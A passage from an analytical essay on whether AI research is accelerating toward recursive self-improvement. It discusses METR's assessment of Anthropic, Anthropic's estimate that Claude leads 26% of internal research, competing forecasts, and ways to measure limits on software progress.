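METR has also looked for acceleration at Anthropic, using internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

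Anthropic's budget was already growing, so continued growth alone doesn't explain a faster pace. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, and compute was growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 16-fold a year to double the pace. A one-off increase in compute is easier to arrange. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph and shows that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Larger models take more compute to train, so part of the apparent doubling may come from Anthropic spending more on compute.

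A new training method could also have doubled the pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. If so, the pace should now stay near its new level, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising it. A few more models may be enough to show which explanation is right.

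Anthropic measures the feedback loop more directly by estimating how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the method, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

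These figures look explosive or modest depending on which share one follows. The share of work that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months, to 26%, but it cannot double twice more because it cannot exceed 100%. The share that people lead or do jointly with AI fell only from 99% to 74%. If that remaining work determined how long research takes and the rest took no time, research would go just 1.35 times as fast. The 26% also depends on where the rating scale separates "collaborates" from "leads", since a small improvement can move many kinds of work across that boundary at once.

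Spending could account for much of the rise. A company that buys more AI labour can delegate more tasks, even if neither its models nor the quality of the work has improved. To show that feedback is growing, Anthropic would need to compare the rise with the amount of research each dollar or hour of compute produced.

### Two forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about how much to rely on such evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless society deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

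Ege Erdil, the sceptic about large software gains mentioned earlier, expected slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has previously argued that growth in compute drives progress in algorithms. On that view, a year of fast progress while compute is growing rapidly is weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve with fixed compute.

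The two forecasts cover slightly different events, but they are closer than they sound. Moving from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Evidence about a particular limit could be that strong, but another year of rising capability scores would be much weaker, because rapid growth in compute could raise scores even without an explosion.

### Measuring the limits themselves

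Each limit on AI research has its own measurement, and some could reveal it before overall growth slows.

| Possible limit | What to measure | Sign that the limit is taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas run out | Returns to software research (r) on fixed compute, every few months | r falls towards 1 |
| Compute for experiments is scarce | Gain in software efficiency per large experiment | The gain stops rising as AI researchers multiply |
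| Cycles have a minimum length | Time until an improvement helps to build the next model | The time stops shrinking |
| Some tasks need people | Human hours in a typical research project | The hours stop falling |

Repeated measurements of r would show how fast good ideas are running out. Suppose r fell from 1.4 to 1.2 while software efficiency doubled four times, and kept falling at the same rate per doubling. It would drop below 1 after four more doublings and reach zero, where software efficiency hits its ceiling, 20 doublings after that. But the historical estimate for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, an interval eight times as wide as the fall in this example. Only deliberate experiments, which Ho and Whitfill call for, are likely to measure r precisely enough to detect such a fall.

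Those experiments have to hold compute fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But they are only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale, because some of them work best in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found. An efficiency gain of 2.5 times is about three-quarters as many doublings as a gain of 3.3 times, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

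Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, before compute has grown much, but Forethought's earlier correction removed nearly half of r. AI companies could settle this by publishing how efficient their new methods are at the previous year's scale. Outsiders have much less evidence, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

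Holding compute fixed doesn't remove every effect of spending. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Companies can buy data, so some of the apparent return to research may come from spending.

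A company could test whether compute for experiments is the limit without waiting for its overall progress to slow. It could give one team a hundred times as many AI researchers as another but the same amount of compute. In the earlier example, the larger team would do about 9 times as much research if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and 83 times as much if it were 2.

OpenAI's task success rates are relevant to the last row of the table, but the cycle times and experimental results needed for the other rows are mostly private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and data on which research investments succeed would also help competitors. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal systems and data, so they could track these numbers without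 publishing them.
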